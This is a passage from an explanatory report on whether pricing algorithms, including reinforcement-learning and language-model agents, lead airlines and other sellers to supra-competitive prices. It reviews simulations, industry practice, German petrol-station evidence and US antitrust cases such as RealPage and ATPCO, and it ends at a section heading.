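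The same shocks had different effects under other assumptions about customers. In a market where sales fall in a straight line as price rises, the index for Double DQN rose from 0.05 to 1.35. Particle swarm optimisation also scored above 1 in that market while charging close to the competitive price, so the high index can hardly be a sign of collusion. In a market where customers prefer the nearer of two sellers, the index rose from 0.42 to 0.58, and prices rose too.

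It is therefore still unclear whether random demand makes collusion between airlines more or less likely. Any test would need benchmarks calculated for the same random demand the programs face.

### Pairing different programs

Most experiments pair a program with a copy of itself, but two airlines might use different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, compared the two cases using language models, which received their instructions in words instead of learning prices from scratch. Two identical models instructed to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one model faced a Q-learning program instead, prices were 8% above the competitive level if that program kept learning and 2% above it if it did not. Keppo and colleagues say prices were lower because the Q-learning program could not interpret the language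 model's signals of cooperation.

Smaller differences also affected prices. If only one of the two language models took long-run profit into account, prices were 10% above the competitive level, and if one had less data about its rival's prices, they were 7% above it. But pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

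Experiments with other kinds of program give less support to the idea that variety lowers prices. Deng and colleagues conclude that pairing deep Q-learning with PPO makes high prices less likely, but their results are mixed. They trained the two in separate copies of the market and exchanged the updated programs every 1,000 rounds. In the copy where PPO was learning, PPO charged about the competitive price and earned nearly the monopoly profit. Meanwhile, the deep Q-learning program raised its price towards the monopoly level but earned only about the competitive profit.

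In Sravon and colleagues' study, Double DQN and plain Q-learning reached 0.43 and 0.40 against each other, about the same as when each faced a copy of itself. Some of their other mixed pairs earned less than competitive profits. Han found that one deep Q-learning program priced competitively against a copy of itself but charged more against a plain Q-learning program. Mixing programs often disrupts high prices, but it cannot be relied on to do so.

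### Threats or unfinished learning?

In *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) argue that researchers too often treat high prices as proof of collusion. In their view, programs collude only if they respond to each other's past prices in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable. High prices without such a response may just mean the programs have not learned to compete.

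By that standard, Pai and colleagues find little collusion among deep-learning programs. They consider the evidence from the airline experiment weak because a forced price cut provoked only a mild reaction. Han's programs at 1.79 are a clearer example of high prices without threats, since their rivals never reacted to a price cut.

The most common test forces one program to cut its price, which shows only whether its rival reacts and whether that particular cut is profitable. In work cited by Pai and colleagues, Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found that plain Q-learning programs also respond to a forced price *increase* with lower prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found the same. No colluding firm would want to punish an increase, so the reaction to a cut may not be a punishment either.

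A more demanding test is to stop one program from learning and train a new one against it. The new program can try price cuts of any size and duration. If the old program retaliates strongly enough to make undercutting unprofitable, the new one should learn to keep its own price high.

Deng and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, although their aim was to compare methods. They trained pairs of plain Q-learning programs, then froze one and let a deep Q-learning or PPO program learn against it. The frozen programs went on charging about 1.75 to 1.80, while the new ones settled at about 1.60. The new programs earned more than half the monopoly profit, and the frozen ones earned about what they would have under competition. On average, then, the new programs profited from undercutting the frozen ones, whose high prices did not deter them.

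If a new program finds no profitable way to undercut, the result is harder to interpret, because that program may also have learned badly. In small markets, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the best response exactly, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. Friedrich and colleagues ran neither check on their airline programs.

Researchers can also pair a trained program with a new opponent. In the 2020 experiment, this removed most of the extra profit. Friedrich and colleagues describe a similar result by Nicolas Eschenbaum and co-authors, whose programs at first competed against new opponents and returned to high prices only after further learning. The strategies are therefore tailored to a familiar partner, but these tests cannot establish whether threats sustain the high prices, because human managers who collude may also need time to understand a new rival.

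Together, the tests provide little evidence that deep-learning programs sustain high prices through threats. The evidence is stronger for plain Q-learning, because about half the sessions in the 2020 experiment ended in true equilibria. The airline programs are harder to classify, because they learned to undercut before they learned to raise fares.

The strict definition may also be too narrow. Friedrich and colleagues mention theoretical work by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and co-authors in which prices stay close to the monopoly level without either seller threatening to punish the other. One seller commits to a common type of learning algorithm, and the other chooses prices that do not depend on what the first one does. These prices are stable because neither seller could do better by switching strategy.

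### High prices from a wrong demand model

Firms can reach high prices with much simpler software. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that looks most profitable. The sellers' estimates leave out the rival's price, much as EMSR-b leaves out rivals.

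A small example shows how the error arises. Suppose each of two firms has no costs and sells

100 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

units. If both charge $30, each sells 70. A firm that alone raises its price to $34 sells 62, so it loses two customers for each extra dollar. But if both firms raise their prices to $34 at the same time, each sells 66 and loses only one customer per dollar. A firm that ignores its rival will conclude that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are.

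If the two prices always move together, each firm will estimate its sales as 100 minus its own price. It will then charge the monopoly price of $50 and earn $2,500. The competitive price is about $33. Either firm could earn about $2,800 by cutting its price to $37.50 while its rival stayed at $50. Each keeps its price at $50 without any threat from the other, because it wrongly estimates that the cut would reduce its profit to about $2,340.

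Baek and colleagues prove that prices can start moving together without any coordination. Each seller first tries random prices independently of the other, then sets prices based on its estimates of demand. If both sellers' early prices are similar on average and on the same side of the competitive price, later prices end up above it. For example, two sellers that start below the competitive price both raise their prices. Because the prices rise together, customers look less price-sensitive, so the sellers raise prices further.

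The model can be solved exactly when both sellers start from the same average price and vary it very little. If that average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, both sellers eventually charge the monopoly price. If it lies between the two, their prices stay where they started. Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment rents in Greater Boston, using demand estimates from the real market. The simulated rents rose above the competitive level under a broad range of starting conditions.

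*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) shows that prices converge to the competitive level if sellers never stop experimenting, even if every seller ignores its rivals. A seller's random price changes are independent of its rivals' prices, so with enough of them the seller learns how customers respond to its own price. If the experiments become smaller over time, prices can settle at many different levels. In three simulated runs with identical settings, they ended near the competitive level, near the monopoly level and in between.

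Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller that includes rivals' prices in its estimates earns more than one that does not. Once all sellers do so, prices are competitive. Deliberately ignoring rivals is therefore a poor way to keep prices high, though firms may still ignore them because their systems are old or data on rivals are costly.

For airlines, ignoring rivals can also push fares down, as it did in the downward spiral of the 2008 simulation.

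### Does the reason matter to customers?

Keppo and colleagues reply to the critics that "what harms consumers is elevated prices, not the cognitive process producing them." They add that nobody can verify how human executives reason when they keep prices high, and that enforcers act on conduct instead. They are right about the harm. A passenger who pays $193 for a seat that would cost $169 under competition loses $24, whether the airlines' programs sustain the fare through threats of retaliation or have failed to learn.

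The reason prices are high affects how long they are likely to last. If threats sustain them, undercutting is unprofitable, and even a well-informed airline will not cut its fare. If they result from a mistake, an airline with better software can profit by charging less, as the new programs did against the frozen ones in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

Such a mistake can still last a long time if it costs each airline little. At the fares that Friedrich and colleagues' deep Q-learning programs typically reached, undercutting offered a gain of 1% or less. An airline could easily miss a gain that small when bookings vary from day to day.

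## Do airlines price this way, and what do real markets show?

Most airlines do not use programs that learn fares by trial and error. In 2026, a typical airline still forecasts demand and calculates how many seats to hold back. Machine learning improves parts of the calculation, and analysts adjust the results. Some airlines are trying newer AI tools. Delta is the most visible example, but its public description does not explain how its tool arrives at a fare. The strongest field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition comes from German petrol stations.

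### Machine learning on top of a forecast

Amadeus describes its current software as a series of additions to a core that has changed little in more than 40 years. The core forecasts demand and calculates a bid price, which is the revenue the airline can expect to lose later if it sells one more seat today. If the bid price is $120, the airline closes every fare class that sells for less. Early systems made these calculations for each flight separately, but later ones make them for the whole network, because a passenger who changes planes at a hub takes up a seat on two flights.

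Machine learning now helps forecast demand. A conventional formula makes the prediction, and a neural network learns to correct the formula's errors. Amadeus found that such hybrids consistently predicted demand better on realistic airline data than either the formula or a neural network alone. Without the formula, a network may predict, for example, that customers will buy more tickets when fares rise. Airlines' records also contain too few bookings and too little variation in fares to train a very large network well.

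Another addition, dynamic pricing, adjusts the fare for each customer search. The software chooses the fare p that maximises

(p − bid price) × (chance that the customer buys at p)

The chance of a sale can depend on the details of the trip and on rivals' fares. In the made-up example below, the bid price is $100 and a rival cuts its fare on a similar flight.

| Fare | Chance of a sale | Expected gain | Chance after the rival's cut | Expected gain after the cut |
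|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | 50% | $40 | 45% | $36 |
| $220 | 40% | $48 | 20% | $24 |
| $260 | 25% | $40 | 5% | $8 |

The software charges $220 before the rival's cut and $180 after it. Unlike EMSR-b, it reacts to the rival automatically. But the formula doesn't account for how the rival will respond to the lower fare, so the airline is competing for this customer, not punishing the rival. It would be hard to tell the difference from the two airlines' fares alone.

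### Inside a large US airline

Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) obtained internal data and the pricing code of a large, unnamed US airline for *Organizational Structure and Pricing*. Their sample covers 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes between August 2018 and August 2019. The code was EMSR-b, which the airline had used for more than 25 years.

Three of the airline's departments supplied the inputs to EMSR-b, the heuristic that decided how many seats to sell at each fare. One chose the routes and planes, another wrote a menu of about a dozen fares for each route and departure date, and a third forecast demand. EMSR-b treated each flight separately, so when the airline had two flights on the same route on the same day and one filled up, the fare on the other did not change.

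EMSR-b also ignored rival airlines, although the airline faced non-stop competition on 40% of the routes. Pricing staff watched competitors' fares and could match one by adding a low fare to the menu. But if the forecast was high, EMSR-b might put no seats on sale at that fare. Software that works this way cannot learn to punish a rival's price cut, so any retaliation has to come from the staff.

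The menu also made fares move in large steps. *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing* (Walsh, 2023) reports that adjacent fares were sometimes more than $100 apart, when the average one-way fare was about $200. When the calculated value of a seat changed by more than $100, the fare changed only about 20% of the time. The simulated airlines in Friedrich and colleagues' study could change fares in steps of about 1.4%, or less than $3 on a $200 ticket, which makes it much easier for two programs to raise fares together gradually. Walsh reports that airlines have begun to experiment with continuous pricing, which could give a 100-seat flight 100 different fares.

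Analysts inflated the forecasts for 93% of flights, which made EMSR-b hold back more seats for expensive classes. This partly corrected a mistake by the pricing department, which often put fares on the menu that were so low that, by the airline's own demand estimates, a higher fare would have raised revenue despite losing some customers. By inflating the forecasts, the analysts reduced the share of flights priced this low by up to 60%.

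An airline that sells tickets below its own revenue-maximising fare is not charging a monopoly fare on those flights. But a company's internal habit of inflating forecasts can also raise fares without any response to a rival. If two competing airlines both had this habit, an outsider comparing their fares with a textbook benchmark might suspect collusion.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated replacing this process with the dynamic pricing that would maximize the airline's revenue. Leisure travellers gained and business travellers lost, and total welfare (the combined benefit to customers and the airline) was 11% lower than under the airline's actual practice. The simulation did not model how rivals would respond, and the data predate the current wave of AI tools.

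### Why airlines do not learn fares from scratch

Amadeus says an airline could in theory drop the forecast and let a program learn from the airline's own sales, but that this doesn't work in practice. It reports that even for a single daily flight in a perfectly stable market, reinforcement learning needs decades of departures and extensive experiments with prices to match the revenue of a conventional system.

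Amadeus gives several reasons. Airlines have little data on each flight and vary their fares too little to show how customers would respond to other prices. Demand also changes with the season, the day of the week, special events and the airline's own schedule, so a program that needs decades of data would learn partly from customers and flights unlike today's. Reinforcement learning has worked better in areas such as online advertising, where a program can run many experiments and see the results immediately.

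Amadeus sells conventional systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But its estimate is consistent with the simulations, in which Gu's program needed tens of thousands of flights.

An airline could get data faster by pooling its flights. The routes in Hortaçsu and colleagues' sample produced 30,000 departures about every 40 days. Pooling helps only if what a program learns on one route applies to others, and business flights fill very differently from holiday flights. Demand on different routes also tends to rise and fall together, so a program would learn little about the rest of the year from 40 days of flights.

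The other solution is to train the program in a simulator before it sells real tickets. The program then depends on the simulator's assumptions about customers and rivals. A program that learned to keep fares high with a simulated rival might not do so with a real one, just as the programs in the 2020 experiment earned less against unfamiliar opponents.

Because of these obstacles, two airlines are unlikely to train deep Q-learning programs from scratch on live sales soon, as the simulated airlines do. Airlines might still use learning programs in a narrower role, such as adjusting a conventional system's fares. Amadeus writes that AI models in its dynamic pricing layer can experiment with prices when past data are too limited.

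### Fetcherr and Delta

The best-known newer vendor is Fetcherr, an Israeli start-up. Delta first revealed in autumn 2024 that it was using AI to help price a small share of its domestic bookings, according to The Points Guy, a travel website. By July 2025, the share was about 3% of its domestic network, and Delta planned to reach 20% by the end of that year, according to *Delta's AI-Based Personalized Pricing Is Bad for Flyers*, an antitrust economist's opinion piece in The Sling. These appear to be the latest figures Delta has made public.

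Constantin (2026), in *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*, cites Bloomberg in reporting that airlines from Delta to Virgin Atlantic are adopting AI pricing, which mostly means higher fares on busy routes and may mean lower ones on quiet routes. In August 2026, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, predicted that AI could raise profitability by 50% over several years, according to WBAP's *Delta’s AI Bet Could Add Billions And Lift Profitability 50%* (2026). The 50% covers better pricing, lower costs and better operations together, with no separate figure for fares.

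Delta (2025) described the system in a letter to three US senators. It gathers purchasing data for particular routes and flights, forecasts demand, and considers thousands of variables at once. It then recommends fare changes, both up and down, which Delta's analysts oversee and adjust. Delta wrote that it uses only aggregated data and has never set individual fares from personal data. (In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Delta, United and JetBlue to explain whether and how they use such data, as Airways Magazine's *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue* reports.)

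The description could equally fit a forecasting tool with an optimiser or a program that learns from the results of its own prices. Delta also wrote that competitors' offers influence its fares, but did not explain how the system uses them. Without those details, one cannot tell whether the system resembles the simulated programs.

It is also unclear how much control the analysts have. Delta wrote that it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time and that AI would let it respond to the market faster. Analysts can set limits and review unusual recommendations, but they cannot consider every fare. Even a careful analyst might approve a gradual fare increase that looks profitable without knowing that a rival's software had contributed to it.

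A separate question is whether Fetcherr combines bookings or fares from several airlines. A November 2025 letter to Delta from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), quotes Fetcherr's chief executive as saying that the company uses "all the data we can get our hands on". Senator Mark Warner has asked for more transparency about its data collection, according to PYMNTS's *Delta Says It Won’t Use Personal Data to Set Ticket Prices*. Delta wrote that it shares no personal information with Fetcherr, but that does not answer the question, because booking and fare data need not identify any passenger.

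Combining them would bring Fetcherr closer to the role of Gu's central controller, because its customers include airlines that fly some of the same routes. The Sling names Virgin Atlantic and WestJet, and says that both Delta and Virgin Atlantic fly from London to Atlanta, Boston, Los Angeles and New York. But Delta and Virgin Atlantic are a poor example of independent rivals, because Delta has long owned 49% of Virgin Atlantic and, as The Sling notes, some of the overlapping routes are partnerships. Nothing in Delta's description suggests that Fetcherr coordinates its customers' fares.

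Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, called the early results "amazingly favorable unit revenues". Unit revenue is revenue per seat flown, including empty seats, so it can rise while the average fare falls. Suppose a 100-seat flight sells 80 tickets at $200 and earns $16,000. If the airline cuts the average fare by 5%, to $190, and sells 90 tickets, it earns $17,100, and unit revenue rises by about 7%. The results therefore don't support The Sling's conclusion that Delta cannot be lowering its average fare. To tell whether fuller planes or weaker competition raised unit revenue, researchers would need to compare fares and passenger numbers with those on similar routes that did not use the tool.

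### What two competing airlines would earn

Unlike the study of the large US airline, Hortaçsu, Oery and Williams (2022) modeled competition in *Dynamic Price Competition*, using 58 US routes served by two airlines. They had daily fares and all bookings for both airlines, so they knew how many seats each had left. They used these data to estimate what customers would pay at each point before departure, then calculated the competitive benchmark for airlines that adjust their fares continually. Some flights had more than 131 million possible combinations of time and remaining seats.

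In this benchmark, an airline sometimes charges a high fare because its rival is about to sell out. Suppose one airline has 40 seats left and the other has 5. If the second sells its 5 seats soon, the first will have the late customers to itself. The first can gain by keeping its fare high and letting its rival take the early bookings. The airline with 5 seats may keep its fare low, because both benefit once it has sold out. The airlines compete hardest when they have the same number of seats left.

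The learning airline in the Amadeus simulation did much the same when it let its rival fill up with cheap bookings. Its high early fares were not necessarily a sign of collusion, because an airline acting only in its own interest may charge them too. This makes collusion hard to detect from fares alone, since the same fare can be competitive or not depending on how many seats each airline has left.

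Hortaçsu and colleagues compared this benchmark with a market in which each airline had to set one fare per flight and keep it. Total welfare was 2.2% higher with fixed fares, although the airlines sold 6.4% fewer tickets. Continually adjusting fares helped early, price-sensitive customers but weakened competition near departure, when the remaining customers had the least choice. Fares can therefore rise sharply just before departure without any collusion.

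*Dynamic Price Competition* also simulates airlines that follow simple pricing rules based on a real airline's internal practice. In the 2022 version, the rules had mixed effects on revenue but raised total welfare. A revised version reports that they raised airlines' revenue by 4% to 5% above the competitive benchmark and raised consumer surplus (what customers would have paid minus what they did pay) by 3%. This is the model that Yale Alumni Magazine described, in which competing airlines can sell too many seats too early.

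The revenue gain is about as large, in percentage terms, as the profit gain of the PPO pairs in Friedrich and colleagues' simulation. But here the airlines only followed fixed rules, and their passengers were better off too. Earning more than the competitive benchmark therefore does not prove collusion, or even harm. If airlines replaced these rules with programs that competed more effectively, both they and their passengers could lose.

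Unlike the earlier simulations, this evidence takes customers' behaviour from actual bookings, though the fares in each scenario still come from a model. Neither version tested a program that learns by trial and error, so the results are more useful for estimating the competitive benchmark than for predicting what learning programs would do.

### Meeting the same rival on many routes

The simulated airlines in the earlier studies compete on one route, and each flight starts afresh. Real airlines often compete with the same rival on dozens of routes, which economists call multimarket contact. This can make high fares easier to sustain, because a fare cut on one route can bring retaliation on others.

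Suppose two airlines share two routes, and each route earns $100,000 a month at the monopoly fare. Each airline earns $70,000 of this on the route from its own hub and $30,000 on the other. An airline that cuts its fare takes the full $100,000 for one month, after which neither airline earns anything on that route. The discount factor is 0.6. On the route where an airline is weaker, keeping the fare high is worth

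30,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $75,000

so it does better to cut. Its rival has the same reason to cut on the other route, and both high fares collapse. Now suppose a cut on either route brings retaliation on both. Keeping both fares high is worth

(70,000 + 30,000) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $250,000

while cutting both brings in only $200,000. Neither airline cuts, although each would have done so if the routes were separate.

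US fare data fit this theory to some extent. Airlines that compete with each other on more routes tend to charge more similar fares, especially on non-stop flights. But similar fares are weak evidence of coordination, because airlines that compete hard also match each other's fares. Airlines with overlapping networks may also charge similar fares because their costs and customers are similar, rather than because they fear retaliation.

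Any coordination probably comes from people in pricing departments. EMSR-b treats each flight separately, so it cannot retaliate on a different route. A newer system that monitored all of a rival's fares could retaliate across routes faster than people can. Yang and Nayeem (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing and softer competitive behaviors in U.S. Airlines*, propose to test whether software has strengthened the effect, but they have no results yet. They expect systems that track rivals to make retaliation easier, and systems that tailor fares to different customers to make price cuts harder to see. They plan to infer which kind an airline uses from how strongly its fares react to rivals and how widely those fares vary.

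### German petrol stations

The most direct field evidence on pricing software comes from petrol stations, which, unlike airlines, don't have seats to sell before a departure date. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, so both the researchers and rival stations could follow prices across the country.

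The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four signs in a summary of the study: how often a station changes its price, how quickly it responds to rivals, and how it reacts to crude oil prices and to the weather. If at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks, the researchers counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

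Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might buy it when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office may subsidise software for all its stations regardless of conditions in any one town. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%.

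Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins only at stations that had competitors. If better forecasting, rather than weaker competition, were the cause, margins should also have risen at stations without local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated a rise of 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, for markets with two stations. That would add about €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

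When all the stations in a small market had adopted, each was also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The method partly explains the faster response, because response speed was one of the signs used to identify adoption. The difference between cuts and increases is harder to explain this way. The stations also differed in this respect from the plain Q-learning programs that lowered their prices after a rival's increase as well as after a cut.

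In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to compete. The delay is evidence against a built-in rule that raised margins at once. But human managers may also have needed a year to notice that price cuts no longer won customers and to adjust the software's settings.

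The researchers could not identify the cause more precisely because they did not observe the software. They do not know whether the programs used reinforcement learning, or whether competing stations had the same vendor, which might have used data from both. Head offices may also have changed other parts of their pricing when they introduced the software. Clark and Ershov state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

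Even so, the result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of a simplified simulation. Real margins rose where competing stations all appeared to use pricing software, but not where only one appeared to.

Airlines share some of the conditions that may have made this possible. Delta files its fares publicly several times a day, so a rival's software can detect a price cut quickly. But a petrol station can refill its tanks and has no last day of sale, which makes its market more like the 2020 experiment than the market for seats on a flight.

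## When would such pricing break competition law?

Two airlines can break US competition law by letting one program set both their fares or by sharing private price data. They probably don't break it if their separate programs learn to keep fares high without any contact, although passengers may pay the same high fare in all three cases.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against price fixing, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", each of which takes at least two parties. A high fare is therefore not an offence in itself, even if every airline on the route charges it. The government, or a passenger who sues, has to prove that the airlines agreed.

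### What counts as an agreement

Firms can make an illegal agreement without writing anything down. In the plainest case described in *Communication among Competitors* (2022), a law review article, competitors meet to set prices and limit output, each leaves knowing what it has to do, and each then does it. The evidence is stronger if the outcome would have been very different without the meeting, but that requires estimating the alternative outcome. The article considers it a very different case when firms merely take each other's prices into account and make public statements about their industry.

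Tacit collusion, the economists' term for what lawyers call conscious parallelism, is usually lawful. When passengers accused American Airlines, Delta and United of colluding over fares on multi-city trips, American argued that two firms can reach identical decisions independently because they react to similar market pressures, according to Travel Market Report's *airlines respond to lawsuit over combinable fare rules*. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in July 2016 but allowed the passengers to amend it, as Cooley's *Antitrust Claims Nixed In American, Delta, United Fare Row* (2016) reports.

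Tacit collusion is generally legal, partly because competition also produces similar prices. When fuel prices rise, every airline has a reason to charge more. A judge would also struggle to write an order against tacit collusion. In 1962, the antitrust scholar Donald Turner argued that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will respond to its prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a firm that raises its price makes an offer, and a rival that follows accepts it, so courts could call the result an agreement. Courts have mostly sided with Turner. Posner himself, by then an appeals judge, wrote in a 2015 case about text-message prices that tacit collusion is not illegal.

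Plaintiffs seldom have a record of a secret meeting, so courts let them use circumstantial evidence to prove an agreement. But plaintiffs need more than parallel prices, such as suspicious messages or conduct that would have hurt each firm unless its rivals did the same. In another 2016 case, passengers claimed that the largest US airlines had conspired since 2009 to limit seats and keep fares up. The airlines replied that there was no proof of an agreement. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly let the suit proceed, pointing to executives' public statements about the need for "discipline", according to Fortune (2016). Southwest and American later settled for $15 million and $45 million without admitting wrongdoing.

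### One program for two airlines

If two rival airlines agree to let one program set both their fares to maximise their combined revenue, they have agreed to fix prices, even if no person chooses the fares. Gu's simulation of a shared controller is therefore the easiest of the airline experiments to fit under existing law. It also produced the strongest result, with the controller earning about 96% of the monopoly revenue.

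Pricing can create legal risk without harming passengers. US courts treat price fixing as illegal *per se*, so the government does not have to show that prices rose. Two airlines that appointed a joint controller in Gu's market could break the law even if the controller earned them no more than competition would have.

In practice, rivals are more likely to share a program because each has signed its own contract with the same vendor. Lawyers describe this as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and its contracts as the spokes. The rim would be an agreement among the rivals themselves, and without one there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers.

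*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) shows how a court can find an agreement. A Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding among other things that their major films, after the first run, never play at cinemas charging less than 25 cents in the evening. The letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same demand. A distributor that accepted alone would have risked losing business to the others. The Supreme Court held that the distributors' acceptance was enough to infer an agreement among them, even without proof that they had discussed it.

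Two recent disputes over pricing software depended largely on what the vendor did with its customers' private data. In the first, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued several of the hotels and Cendyn, whose software recommends room rates. A district judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the hotels had begun using the software at different times and could reject its recommendations, and because the guests had not plausibly alleged that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2025. By then, the guests had dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and argued only that the hotels' licences for the software restrained trade. The court disagreed, treating the licences as ordinary sales of a product to competing firms.

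In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let renters proceed with a class action against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. He gave weight to the claim that each landlord supplied its private rent data knowing that RealPage would collect the same from competing landlords and use all of it to recommend rents. But he declined to apply the *per se* rule, so the renters would have to win under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh the harm to competition against any benefits. By October 2025, more than two dozen landlords had agreed to pay over $141 million in total to settle.

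The US Department of Justice sued RealPage separately in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing landlords. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine.

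These cases suggest checking whether an airline pricing vendor uses one airline's private data to price another's flights, whether the airlines know this, and how often they override its fares. Modi points out in *Reaching Colluding Altitude* that a rival's data can reach an airline's pricing system through a shared software provider or a common data set. Outsiders can rarely check, because airlines do not disclose the sources of their data. Delta, for example, has not explained whether Fetcherr combines data from several airlines. Gu's controller would raise concerns on all three points, because it sees both airlines' data and makes every decision for them.

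### Would a firm buy such software on its own?

In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), the economist Joseph Harrington models a vendor that designs pricing software to maximise its own profit, while each competing firm decides independently whether to buy it. In the model, the software does not weaken competition between the firms, but it makes prices respond more strongly to changes in demand than they would if each firm had designed its own program. This stronger response raises the firms' profits and leaves customers worse off.

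A vendor that sells to one firm at a time has trouble selling a program that acts like a cartel. The earlier demand example shows why. Each of the two firms has no costs and sells 100 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. Suppose the vendor's program always charges the monopoly price of $50, and a firm without it charges the price that earns it the most given its rival's price. The table shows the first firm's profit before it pays for the program.

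| | Rival uses the program | Rival sets its own price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the program | $2,500 | $1,875 |
| Firm sets its own price | $2,813 | $2,222 |

Each firm earns more without the program, whatever its rival does, but if both use it, each earns $278 more than under competition. A firm that buys the program therefore probably expects something in return, such as a promise that its rival will buy it too. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from this kind of conduct in the cinema case.

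The inference is weaker when the same firms meet repeatedly. Each might keep the program because it fears that if it dropped the program, its rival would too. This is tacit collusion and needs no promise. If software is worth buying whatever the rival does, for instance because it forecasts demand better, a purchase is no evidence of an agreement. Most airline revenue management software is probably like this. A plaintiff would need to know how the program sets prices, not just which airlines have bought it.

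Harrington's later paper, *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion with a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm* (2026), examines vendors that do help firms collude. Modi cites it on the risks of sharing a pricing program.

### How airlines signalled through a fare database

Airlines have already faced a major US case about coordinating fares by computer, though it involved no learning software. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which airlines own, collects each airline's published fares and shares them with the other airlines and with the reservation systems that travel agents use. In December 1992, the Department of Justice sued ATPCO and eight airlines, accusing the airlines of using the database to negotiate fares. The eight were Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, TWA, United and USAir.

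The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) explains how the alleged signals worked. An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, when it would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it would end. To propose an increase, an airline filed a higher fare with a first ticket date some weeks ahead. A rival that agreed filed the same increase with the same date. One that wanted something different filed a counterproposal. An airline could also attach the same footnote code to several fares to show that it wanted rivals to treat them as a package.

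If some airlines had not yet agreed, the others postponed the date and kept negotiating. A Continental employee explained that the new fares "can be delayed again and again" until all participating carriers cooperated. The airlines used computer programs to sort each day's filings and find these patterns. Travel agents could not do the same because their systems showed one route at a time and left out the footnote codes.

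Such a signal cost the airline almost nothing, because a fare not yet on sale cannot lose it any customers and the airline could withdraw the fare before it took effect. Raising a fare already on sale is a real risk, because the airline loses bookings until its rivals follow.

The Department of Justice also described how airlines punished each other. In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few of its daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, two of its hubs. Delta extended the discounts to all its flights on the route. American matched them on all of its flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed a version for only two flights, to start later. At the same time, it filed fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two Delta hubs, with the same prices, footnote code and last ticket date.

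A Delta employee called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its Dallas–Chicago discounts and filed new ones limited to two flights. American then withdrew its Dallas–Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. A return ticket between Dallas and Chicago now cost many travellers up to $138 more. People in pricing departments carried out this retaliation across routes, which the theory of multimarket contact predicts.

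The Department of Justice said it had identified more than fifty agreements covering hundreds of routes. Its economic expert estimated that one agreement cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected.

No court decided whether the signals amounted to an agreement, because the defendants settled without admitting liability. United and USAir settled first, and a court approved their consent decree in November 1993. The other airlines and ATPCO accepted a similar decree, which a court entered in August 1994, according to the Department of Justice's list of filings in *U.S. v. American Airlines*.

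The decrees mainly restricted signals that cost the airlines nothing to send. The airlines could no longer announce planned fares through ATPCO or file a fare "intended solely to communicate" their plans, and they could use last ticket dates only in limited circumstances. ATPCO had to stop distributing fares with a first ticket date and could not show airlines a rival's fare change before sending it to the travel agents' systems. But the 1994 decree expressly allowed an airline to consider all public information about its rivals' fares when setting its own. Under that decree, offering a particular fare was not in itself a violation, whatever other airlines charged.

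The Department of Justice accused American of finding another way to signal despite these rules, by publishing a fare with stricter advance-purchase requirements that applied only to travel from a later date. In 2004, American agreed to pay a $3 million civil penalty and to stop using travel dates when it started or matched a fare increase, the department announced. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) ended the dispute without a ruling on the facts.

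Both decrees had terms of ten years, which would have ended in 2003 and 2004.

### The November 2026 suits over 3Victors

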